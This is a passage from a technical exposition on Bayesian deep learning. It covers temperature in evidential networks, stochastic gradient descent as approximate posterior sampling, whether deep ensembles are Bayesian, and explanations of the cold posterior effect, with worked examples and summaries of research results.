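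E_q[−log π_y] + λ KL(q ‖ prior), with λ = T

As in the earlier calculation about clean labels, confident forecasts need a low temperature λ. With ten classes and a flat prior, the target probability for the correct class of an unambiguous image is 0.18 at λ = 1 and 0.92 at λ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues instead call τ = 1/λ the temperature, so in their notation confident forecasts need a high one.

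Unlike this derivation, the original 2018 method uses squared error instead of log loss and leaves the evidence for the correct class out of the KL term. Liu and colleagues treat the use of squared error as generalised Bayes and call the omission a heuristic. With this omission, nothing limits the correct class's parameter for an unambiguous image, so S can keep growing as long as training continues. Liu and colleagues restore the full KL term and change λ and the strength of the prior during training.

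In practice, developers choose λ by hand. The settings in *probly* (2026) raise it to 1 over 100 passes through CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01 over 5 passes through ImageNet.

### The spread does not shrink with data

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) require that the uncertainty reported under such a loss fall on average as data accumulate and vanish in the limit. Without the KL term, the loss fails this standard, because an average of log losses is lowest when the distribution is a single point, whatever the sample size. For example, after two heads in three tosses, the network would be certain that the coin's probability of heads is exactly 2/3.

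With the KL term, every training example brings its own copy of the prior, as in the Dirichlet reading of label smoothing. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the consequence exactly. (This is not the group behind IVON.) Averaging the loss over the labels of an input gives a fixed target,

Dirichlet with parameters α₀ + η(x)/λ

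where η(x) is the list of true class probabilities. The amount of data does not appear. With a flat prior, S is K + 1/λ for every input the network has learned to predict, whether its label is obvious or a toss-up.

A coin that lands heads in exactly 70% of tosses illustrates how the evidential loss, with a flat prior and λ = 0.1, differs from Bayes's rule.

| Tosses | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Evidential distribution | Standard deviation |
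|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
| 100,000 | Beta(70,001, 30,001) | 0.001 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |

Because 1/λ is 10, the network's output always has the uncertainty appropriate to ten tosses, however many it was trained on. The forecast also stays at 0.667 instead of approaching 0.700. The temperature after n tosses is T = nλ, so it grows with the dataset, as it does when the KL term is not divided by n, and this growth exactly cancels the effect of the new data.

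Setting λ = 1/n would restore Bayes's rule for the coin. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall with the sample size, but object that the analyst would then be choosing the uncertainty rather than learning it from the data. Also, no single λ gives the right spread for every image, because some images have many similar training examples and others have almost none.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ. For the same coin, the average entropy of the class probabilities is 0.545 at λ = 1 and 0.597 at λ = 0.1, while the coin's true entropy is 0.611.

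Shen and colleagues confirmed the main prediction with real networks. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They also found that two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs wrongly gave a distribution concentrated on one point an entropy of zero instead of minus infinity. With this corrected, the theorem about values of λ that are too small no longer holds. The other theorem, that uncertainty fails to vanish when λ is too large, becomes stronger because it holds for every positive λ.

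A simulation by Bengs and colleagues appears to contradict this, probably because it did not use the per-example loss that the paper criticises. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits with 10 tosses to 1.6 with 100,000. The entropy was 6.53 bits both for 100 tosses at λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses at λ = 10, which is the value for a generalised posterior with a single KL penalty for the whole dataset.

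In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks with a frequentist standard, the variation in an ordinary network's forecasts when it was trained on 100 freshly drawn training sets. The evidential intervals differed substantially from this standard, especially where there were no data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude did not fix the mismatch. They describe the KL term as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

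They also examined losses that average the class probabilities before taking the logarithm, as predictively oriented posteriors do. These losses don't push the distribution to collapse, but for a Dirichlet they depend only on the ratios αₖ/S. Parameters of 7 and 3 fit exactly as well as 700 and 300, so without a penalty the spread depends on the random starting weights.

### Replies to the criticism

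Liu and colleagues accept that the spread does not vanish with unlimited data. They argue that it measures "distributional" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities with the network's weights held fixed, rather than uncertainty about the weights. In support, they show that for large S the mutual information between label and class probabilities is about (K − 1)/(2S), which is proportional to vacuity. In their experiments, vacuity also rose and fell with this mutual information, while the disagreement among separately trained networks followed a different pattern.

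The reply correctly identifies what the Dirichlet distribution is over, but the experiment adds little because the mutual information comes from the same Dirichlet as the vacuity, and the two would agree even if both were wrong. Renaming the quantity also does not explain why someone who has seen 100,000 tosses should be as unsure of the coin's bias as after ten.

A more modest defence of evidential networks is that they are useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This requires only a score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and evidential networks often provide one. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that detection improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. They interpret the method as training S to be large on familiar inputs, in the hope that it stays small elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' version scored 92.6 out of 100 at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers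 by vacuity, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier variant. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, however, it scored 85.4, compared with 87.7 for the best earlier variant. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential training as a heuristic, with an entropy term and early stopping to prevent collapse.

Shen and colleagues' remedy keeps the Dirichlet output but gives it a better target. They train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did fall with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images and misclassifications. However, this approach requires training all the other networks first.

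### What each distribution can report

A small change to an ordinary classifier gives a distribution over logits that narrows with more data. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) puts a normal distribution over the weights of the final layer only, and fits it at T = 1 with one KL term for the whole dataset. The variance of a logit then depends on how well the data determine the weights that multiply the input's features.

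| Method | What the distribution is over | What sets its spread | Uncertainty it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational information bottleneck | Features of one input | β and the ambiguity of the label | Aleatoric, through the decoder's forecast |
| Variational classification | Features within one class | The assumed class distributions and β | Aleatoric, given the features |
| Evidential deep learning | Class probabilities of one input | λ, on familiar inputs | Aleatoric, distorted by λ, and a ranking by unfamiliarity |
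| Variational Bayesian last layer | Final-layer weights | The data and the prior | Aleatoric, and epistemic about the final layer |

The last-layer method still treats the features as known. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, both images get the same logit variance and the same predicted uncertainty.

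## Stochastic gradient descent as a posterior sampler

The loss of an ordinary classifier has no term that rewards a spread-out distribution over the weights, but the optimiser might produce one anyway. At a constant learning rate, the minibatch noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually keeps the weights moving around a minimum. If this movement had the right size and shape, the weights visited late in training would be draws from a posterior.

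### Langevin dynamics

Some algorithms add noise to gradient descent for exactly this purpose. Let U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), the negative log posterior up to a constant, and repeat the step

w ← w − δ ∇U(w) + √(2δT) ξ

where δ is a small step size and ξ is a fresh standard normal number for every weight. Physicists call the continuous-time version Langevin dynamics. After many small steps, w has a density close to exp(−U/T), rescaled to integrate to one. This is the Bayesian posterior at T = 1 and a cold posterior at lower T.

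A single weight with U = kw²/2 shows why the noise must have this size. Each gradient step multiplies w by 1 − δk, which shrinks its variance, and the noise adds 2δT to the variance. These effects balance when the variance is T/(k(1 − δk/2)), which approaches the correct value, T/k, as δ shrinks. At δk = 0.1, the variance is about 5% too large.

Wenzel and colleagues used a version with momentum for the cold posterior experiments in the next section, and worked out how its settings correspond to those of an ordinary optimiser. If J = U/n is the usual mean training loss, η the learning rate and β the momentum, their basic update becomes

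v ← βv − η ∇J(w) + √(2(1 − β)ηT/n) ξ, then w ← w + v

With η = 0.1, β = 0.9, n = 50,000 and T = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0006 per weight. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and the update is SGD with momentum.

The sampler's prior also depends on the size of the noise. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, write the noise as √(2ηt) ξ and use a mean loss, so their temperature t is T/n in the notation used here. Their prior variance, t/λ, therefore matches the T/(nλ) found earlier for weight decay λ.

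Training without noise differs from sampling at a very low temperature because, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains, the order of the limits matters. If the noise goes to zero before the running time goes to infinity, gradient descent can stay forever in whichever minimum it reaches. In the opposite order, the sampler can escape from any minimum, and lowering the temperature T then concentrates it on the best ones.

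### Minibatch noise in place of added noise

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked what happens if the minibatches provide all the noise. They made four assumptions:

1. The noise in the gradient is normal, with covariance C/B for a batch of B examples.
2. C is constant over the region that the weights visit.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
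4. The loss in that region is quadratic, with a positive definite matrix A of second derivatives.

The weights then settle into a normal distribution centred on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that solves

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) C

For one weight with curvature a and noise variance c, this gives a variance of ηc/(2aB). The posterior at temperature T has variance T/(na), so the two are equal when

T = nηc/(2B)

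A larger learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum raises this effective temperature. A momentum coefficient β divides the learning rate in the formula by 1 − β, so β = 0.9 raises the temperature tenfold compared with no momentum.

With many weights, the match depends on the shape of the noise. If C = cI, with the same noise in every direction, then Σ = (ηc/2B) A⁻¹. This is the covariance of a posterior at the temperature above. (If the loss includes weight decay, it is a cold posterior with prior variance 1/(nλ), or equivalently a tempered posterior with prior variance T/(nλ).)

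But ignoring weight decay, a well-specified model has C = A at its optimum. For the spam filter, the gradient for one email is the predicted probability p minus the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The variance of this gradient is p(1 − p), which is also the second derivative of the loss. The solution is then Σ = (η/2B) I, so the variance is the same in every direction, whatever the curvature.

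The table compares the two cases for a loss with one steep and one flat direction, using n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and B = 100.

| Direction | Curvature | Posterior variance, T = 1 | SGD variance, C = I | SGD variance, C = A | Effective T, C = A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

With C = I, the effective temperature is 25 in both directions. With C = A, SGD varies the weights too much in directions that the data determine well and too little in directions that the data determine poorly, so no single temperature describes the result.

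Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings the SGD distribution closest to the T = 1 posterior, measured by KL(SGD ‖ posterior):

η = (2B/n) × d / trace(C)

where d is the number of weights. At this rate, the effective temperatures average one across directions. In the example with C = A, the rate is 0.0079 and the temperatures are 1.98 and 0.02, so even the best learning rate leaves a large error in the shape.

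Replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2B/n) C⁻¹ removes the error under the four assumptions. For a large network, this matrix is too big to store, and a diagonal version is only approximate. In the example with C = A, Adam's rescaling of the gradients would make the variance proportional to 1/√a, while the posterior variance is proportional to 1/a.

Minibatch noise also affects algorithms that add their own noise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses the Langevin step with a minibatch gradient. In the quadratic case with small steps and equal noise in all directions, the temperatures of the added noise and the minibatch noise sum to T + nηc/(2B). With the settings in the table and c = 1, a sampler intended for T = 1 would run at a temperature of about 26. Shrinking the step solves this, because the minibatch contribution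 falls in proportion to η, but it also slows exploration. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) also notes that SGLD with a fixed step size converges to a biased distribution.

Mandt and colleagues predicted covariances that closely matched those of SGD on a linear regression of wine quality. They also argue that, under their assumptions, no sampler of this kind can produce more than one effectively independent draw per pass through the data. Sampling a posterior this way would therefore take considerably more computation than training to a single point.

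### SGD as variational inference with a different loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, drop the quadratic assumption. They show that the long-run distribution of SGD minimises

E_q[Φ(w)] − (η/2B) H(q)

where H is the entropy and Φ is some function of the weights. This is the variational objective with a uniform prior, and η/(2B) is the temperature for a mean loss. However, Φ equals the training loss only if the gradient noise is the same in every direction. In the quadratic example with C = A, Φ is ‖w‖²/2 around the minimum, so it contains no information about which directions are steep.

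The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ as −η/(2B) times the log of the long-run density. As an earlier section showed, any positive density minimises an objective of this form for a suitable Φ. The more substantial claim, that Φ depends on the architecture and the data but not on η or B, requires an extra assumption about the part of the motion that circulates without changing the density.

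Their measurements are better evidence against the simple posterior reading. In small image classifiers, the rank of the noise covariance C was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. Large networks cannot have a full-rank C, because its rank is always below the number of training examples. For the 50-layer ImageNet network discussed earlier, with 25.6 million weights and 1.28 million photographs, the rank can be at most 5% of the number of weights without data augmentation.

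Minibatch sampling creates no variance in directions that don't affect any example's loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights to zero along these directions, so SGD has no variance there, but the posterior keeps the full variance of the prior. SGD therefore omits the posterior uncertainty in the directions that the data constrain least.

Chaudhari and Soatto also trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' movements contained slow periodic components and stayed correlated for a long time, so the weights were not moving at random around a minimum. This fits the theory's prediction of closed loops.

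### Networks that are still moving or fit the data perfectly

Most training runs end long before SGD reaches a long-run distribution. With learning rate η, the influence of the starting point in a direction with curvature a takes about 1/(ηa) steps to fall to 37% of its initial size. At η = 0.1 and a = 0.00001, that is a million steps, or 2,000 passes through 50,000 examples in batches of 100. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards zero as training ends, which lowers the effective temperature.

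If a network fits every example perfectly and the gradient is zero for each one, then C is zero too and SGD stops. The posterior still has spread, because many weight settings can fit equally well.

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies posteriors of this kind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with the loss a²b² for two weights between −1 and 1, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The loss is below 0.0001 in about 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the bowl a² + b², a region roughly 700 times smaller. The theory's learning coefficient is smaller when more of the nearby weight settings are almost as good as the best one. It is 1 for the bowl, half the number of weights, and 1/2 for a²b².

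As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates where the zero-loss set is most singular, which here is the point where the two axes cross. Gradient descent with very small steps instead keeps a² − b² constant, so from (0.9, 0.5) it ends at (0.75, 0). If every training example has loss a²b², there is no minibatch noise to move it along the axis towards the crossing. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes how, more generally, SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

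*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which region the posterior favours from the question of how long SGD takes to reach it. For two regions with equal training loss, the posterior odds grow roughly like n, the number of training examples, raised to the difference in learning coefficients. With 50,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds favour the region with the smaller coefficient by about 2.5 billion to one, ignoring constants. But they don't measure how long SGD takes to get there. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early and generalises only after much more training, so training can take a long time even when the posterior odds are overwhelming.

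### Two tests from 2025

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compared SGD directly with a sampled posterior. They trained many identical small networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons and used SGLD to approximate the posterior around them. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share under SGD with its share under the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster much more than the posterior did. After they adjusted the SGD shares with a temperature derived from their theory, the KL divergence between the two sets of shares was only 0.009.

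This evidence is weaker than the number makes it seem. The adjustment has a free scale, which they chose by how well the theory then fitted the SGD solutions. Agreement on the shares of a few clusters also does not test the shape of the distribution within each cluster.

Their other measurements cast doubt on whether larger networks ever reach a steady state. Late in training, the distance the weights had moved grew as a power of the number of steps. For a language model with a million parameters, the exponent was 0.33, so moving twice as far took about eight times as many steps. For an 18-layer image classifier, it was 0.004, so ten times as many steps would move the weights only 1% further.

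The second study concerns networks whose normalisation layers make the output depend only on the direction of the weights. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, assume equal noise in all directions on the sphere. SGD then settles into a distribution over directions proportional to exp(−L/t), where L is the mean loss and

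t = √( ηλσ² / (2(d − 1)) )

Here σ² is the noise variance per weight when the weights have length 1. For cross-entropy, this is a tempered posterior with T = nt and the uniform prior on directions described earlier for such networks. With a million weights, n = 50,000, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and σ² = 1, T would be 0.25. Quadrupling either the learning rate or the weight decay would double T.

Real gradient noise does not satisfy the theory's assumption, yet Sadrtdinov and colleagues report that the theory still predicted how the entropy of the weights changes with learning rate and weight decay in trained networks. This supports the claim that these two settings control the spread of the weights, but a distribution can have the predicted entropy without having the shape of a posterior.

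### Training a weight distribution with no KL term

Developers can also give the weights an explicit distribution and rely on the optimiser to preserve its spread. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) initialise a normal distribution over the weights at the prior and train its mean and covariance on the expected loss alone. Removing the KL term sets T to zero in the variational objective, so a distribution concentrated on a single point is one minimiser. But a model with more weights than examples has many minimisers, and the initialisation determines which one gradient descent reaches.

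For linear regression with more weights than examples, Wenger and colleagues prove that if gradient descent converges to a minimum, it reaches the zero-loss distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite when the spread in some direction shrinks to zero, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite. The theorem also covers SGD and momentum.

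A model with two weights and one training example shows how this differs from Bayes's rule. The prediction is w₁ + w₂ and the label is 2. If both weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, gradient descent gives a mean of (1, 1), no variance in w₁ + w₂ and an unchanged variance of 2 in w₁ − w₂. The tempered posterior approaches the same distribution as T goes to zero. But if the second weight has a prior variance of 4, the results are different:

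| Method | Mean of (w₁, w₂) | Variance of w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from the prior | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Tempered posterior as T → 0 | (0.4, 1.6) | 3.2 |

In the posterior, the weight with the wider prior accounts for more of the label, and the label reduces the uncertainty in the difference between the two weights. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, which leaves their difference unchanged. Its result is a form of generalised variational inference, a framework from Knoblauch and colleagues that allows the Wasserstein distance to replace the KL divergence.

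A second theorem covers two-class problems that a linear model can separate perfectly. The spread again vanishes at the training inputs and matches the prior in directions the data do not cover. The proof assumes an exponential loss, full-batch gradient descent and a condition on the examples nearest the class boundary. Wenger and colleagues expect the result to extend to cross-entropy but have not proved it.

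No corresponding theorem exists for deep networks, where they expect the optimiser's influence to be more complex. They tested the method on four image datasets, with distributions over the weights of only the first and last layers. One weight sample per step was enough, and the method needed as little as 10% more memory. Accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary network. Log loss and calibration improved, but fitting a logit temperature also improved them consistently. The method's advantage was clearer on corrupted images, where it gave better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble of networks on every dataset, although the ensemble was more accurate.

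These results show that the method is useful and takes little compute. They are only indirect evidence for the theory, because most layers had no distribution over their weights and, except on the simplest dataset, started from pretrained weights. In directions that training did not change, the spread is still the one the developer initially chose, so its quality depends on that choice.

### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

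A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Wenger and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, their method gives the same distribution over weights as an ensemble whose starting weights are drawn from the prior.

The argument for calling ensembles Bayesian is that a network's posterior has many separate peaks. Wilson and Izmailov argue that an ensemble approximates the posterior predictive by averaging over several of these peaks, while a Gaussian approximation covers only one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews support for this view, including evidence that networks trained from different starting points reach regions separated by high loss.

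The same review describes a modification by Tim Pearce and coauthors in which the penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The ensemble then approximates a posterior, though the approximation can be rough. In the earlier example of four measurements averaging 1, the ensemble has the correct mean of 0.8 but a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.20. Adding fresh noise to the measurements for each member supplies the missing variance.

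In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary deep ensembles are not Bayesian. They prove that when the loss has separate minima, the share of an infinitely large ensemble that reaches each minimum equals the probability of starting in the region that leads to it. If 70% of starting points lead to one minimum, that minimum gets a weight of 70%, even if the posterior gives it 5%. Adding members to a finite ensemble estimates these shares more precisely but does not bring the shares themselves closer to the posterior.

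Ensembles can also miss uncertainty when the loss has only one minimum. For the spam filter with four emails and λ = 0.25, the only minimum is at w = 0.505. Every member would end there and the ensemble would show no disagreement, even though the Laplace approximation at T = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.72. Disagreement shows that training can reach different solutions, which doesn't necessarily mean that data are scarce.

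Adding Langevin noise to each member makes an ensemble converge to the posterior if training continues long enough. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles, Langevin ensembles, and Langevin ensembles whose members also repel one another on eight regression datasets. Ordinary ensembles had the lowest log loss on three, Langevin ensembles on three and the repelling version on two.

They explain the lack of a clear winner with a one-dimensional loss that has 2,000 minima. Of the 20 members they trained, 16 were each alone in a minimum, and the noise moved them around within it but not to another. The initial weights therefore determined the result for all three methods. This explanation is convincing for a handful of large networks, where it also means that the Langevin version's guarantee has little practical value.

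More recent results also favour ordinary ensembles. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on many synthetic datasets to make Bayesian predictions on new tables. Ensembles improved the log predictive score by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member on tables whose sizes fell within the training range. They achieved most of the gain of more elaborate samplers with the same computation per prediction and no temperature to tune.

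An ensemble can achieve such gains even if its members do not represent a posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that the guarantee from Jensen's inequality described earlier also covers ensembles, however the developer obtained the networks.

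## Why neural networks often predict better at temperatures below one

If a model is correct and inference is exact, cooling the posterior should make predictions worse on average, and with enough data it should hardly affect them. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that two ordinary neural networks predicted much better at temperatures far below one. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for this cold posterior effect, and more than one is probably right. Data augmentation seems to account for most of the original result on images, but the effect also appears in experiments without it.

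### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained the second network, a "CNN-LSTM" with convolutional and recurrent layers, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. At each temperature they ran the Langevin sampler described in the previous section, with minibatch gradients and momentum. In each cycle of the sampler, the step size started high and fell to zero, and they saved the weights at the end. On CIFAR-10, 1,500 passes through the data gave 27 weight settings, whose predictions they averaged.

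At T = 1, the averaged predictions were correct on 88.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2%. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved substantially at temperatures below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. On IMDB, accuracy at T = 1 was 82.0%, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE) for both networks.

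Low temperatures were already common in this kind of sampling. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used them. In two of these, a mistake in the original code lowered the temperature, to 1/√n in one case and 1/√50,000 (about 0.004) in the other.

### The baseline had a narrower prior

The CIFAR-10 comparison with SGD is indirect because the two methods used different priors. The sampler's prior gave every weight a variance of 1, while the SGD baseline used a separately tuned L2 coefficient of 0.002. By the formula σ² = T/(nλ), that coefficient corresponds at T = 1 to a prior variance of 0.01, or 0.005 if the code omits the factor of one half from the penalty. The baseline's prior variance was therefore 100 or 200 times smaller than the sampler's. With the sampler's prior, a tempered posterior would have the same penalty only at T = 100 or 200, so the baseline was not a colder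 version of the sampler's model.

This mismatch does not explain the effect. Wenzel and colleagues tried several prior variances for the sampler, including 0.01, and the best temperature was well below one each time. ResNet-20 also has normalisation layers, which make the scale of most weights irrelevant to its output. In another experiment, they gave SGD and the sampler the same prior. The single network trained by SGD still had the lower cross-entropy when both methods used all of CIFAR-10's training images, although the sampler did better with few training images.

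The SGD baseline on IMDB used the sampler's prior throughout, but its reported score is biased upward because the test set was used to decide when to stop. The network overfitted after about ten passes through the training data, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any pass.

### Tests of the sampler

A poor sampler could produce a cold posterior effect even if the true posterior predicted well. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler using the momentum variables, whose distribution is known exactly at any temperature. For ResNet-20, 2 of 132 groups of variables fell outside their 99% intervals, about as many as chance would produce. When they removed two refinements from the sampler, 51 groups were too hot, yet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.9%, so decent accuracy is not evidence of accurate sampling. Even a sampler that follows the dynamics correctly can miss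 large parts of the posterior, which this check would not detect.

They also generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior. T = 1 has to be best on average for such data, and it was, both for their sampler and for a more exact one. On the real data, using more weight settings did not make T = 1 the best temperature. By extrapolation, an infinite number would lower the CIFAR-10 cross-entropy at T = 1 from about 0.36 to 0.34, which is still worse than the colder posteriors. SGD started from a sampled weight setting reached the usual accuracy, so the sampler had not removed some useful property of the initial weights.

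The evidence on batch size is less clear. Lowering T might help only because it offsets the extra heat from minibatch noise. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below one were best at every batch size from 32 to 256, so minibatch noise cannot be the whole explanation there. It may matter more on IMDB. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, by Laurence Aitchison, interprets the same experiments as showing that very small batches amplify the benefit of temperatures below one.

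### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed minibatch noise by sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC gives the weights a random push, follows the gradient of the full training loss for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the finite step size. If it runs for long enough, it samples from the true posterior.

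On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images. The experiment ran three chains on 512 specialised chips and kept 720 samples, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The distribution of weights differed somewhat between chains, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence test.

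All the posterior samplers in the table ran at T = 1, and no method used data augmentation. The last column averages over 16 kinds of image corruption, such as added noise, at five strengths.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling with minibatches | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Sampler of Wenzel and colleagues | 87.5% | 73.4% |
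| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On ordinary test images, the most exact sampler, run without cooling, predicted best. Of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 tested with HMC on IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors had slightly lower ECE. The code released by Wenzel and colleagues, run with its default settings, reached 85.5% on IMDB at T = 1, well above the published figure. The original IMDB result therefore seems to depend on the sampler's settings.

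Izmailov and colleagues did reproduce the CIFAR-10 result, and traced it to data augmentation. They ran the original sampler with and without augmented images, and with either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation. Of these two layers, only batch normalisation makes each image's output depend on the other images in its batch.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
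|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped by about four percentage points with augmentation but hurt without it. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation and found that cooling still had a small effect on accuracy (87.8% at T = 0.019 against 87.1% at T = 1), while cross-entropy was almost identical. They called the result slightly inconclusive. In both experiments, the large effect depended on augmentation.

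T = 1 is still not a practical choice for image classifiers. HMC's accuracy of 89.6% is the best in its table, but the SGD baseline that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2%. Augmentation improves accuracy more than exact inference does here, so a Bayesian method has to be able to use it.

### Why corrupted images favour cooling

On corrupted images, HMC at T = 1 was about as accurate as one SGD network and much less accurate than an ensemble of 50. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network trained on clean handwritten digits. When they added strong noise to the test images, SGD classified nearly 60% correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20%. At T = 0.001, HMC matched SGD. They expect lowering the temperature to work on corrupted CIFAR-10 too, but did not test it.

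Their explanation is that each HMC sample fits the training data less closely than an SGD solution does. Averaging the samples' predictions makes up for this on familiar images but not on noisy ones. Weights that the training data doesn't constrain probably also contribute. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them keep their prior variance of 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 in those pixels then gives the next layer extra random input with a standard deviation of about 3. At T = 0.001, the cold posterior reduces this to about 0.1. A narrower prior on those weights would have a similar effect at T = 1.

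### Labels with less noise than the model expects

A classifier's likelihood has no parameter for label noise. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors imply far more noise than benchmark datasets contain. For one two-class model, they calculated that a second label for the same image would differ from the first with probability 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01. The lower figure is more reasonable for carefully checked photographs of cats and dogs.

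They tested the idea in Gaussian-process regression, which puts a normal prior directly on functions and allows exact inference at every temperature. They generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The best temperature was 1 when the model assumed the correct noise, below 1 when it assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. Overestimating the noise can therefore produce a cold posterior effect even when inference is exact.

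Adlam and colleagues also found the effect in a classifier equivalent to an infinitely wide network, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, apparently without augmentation. This is a counterexample to the claim that the effect always requires augmentation, though sampling so many unknown function values is itself difficult.

Aitchison argues that labels are so clean because the people who assemble a dataset discard ambiguous images. In this model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network gives a label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S, which is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S.

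Suppose three people independently label an email, each saying "spam" with the network's probability of 0.9. They all say "spam" with probability 0.729, all say "not spam" with probability 0.001, and disagree with probability 0.27. Disagreement gives a meaning to the extra class that Wenzel and colleagues had rejected on the grounds that it could never occur. Under this interpretation, examples in the extra class do occur but are left out of the dataset.

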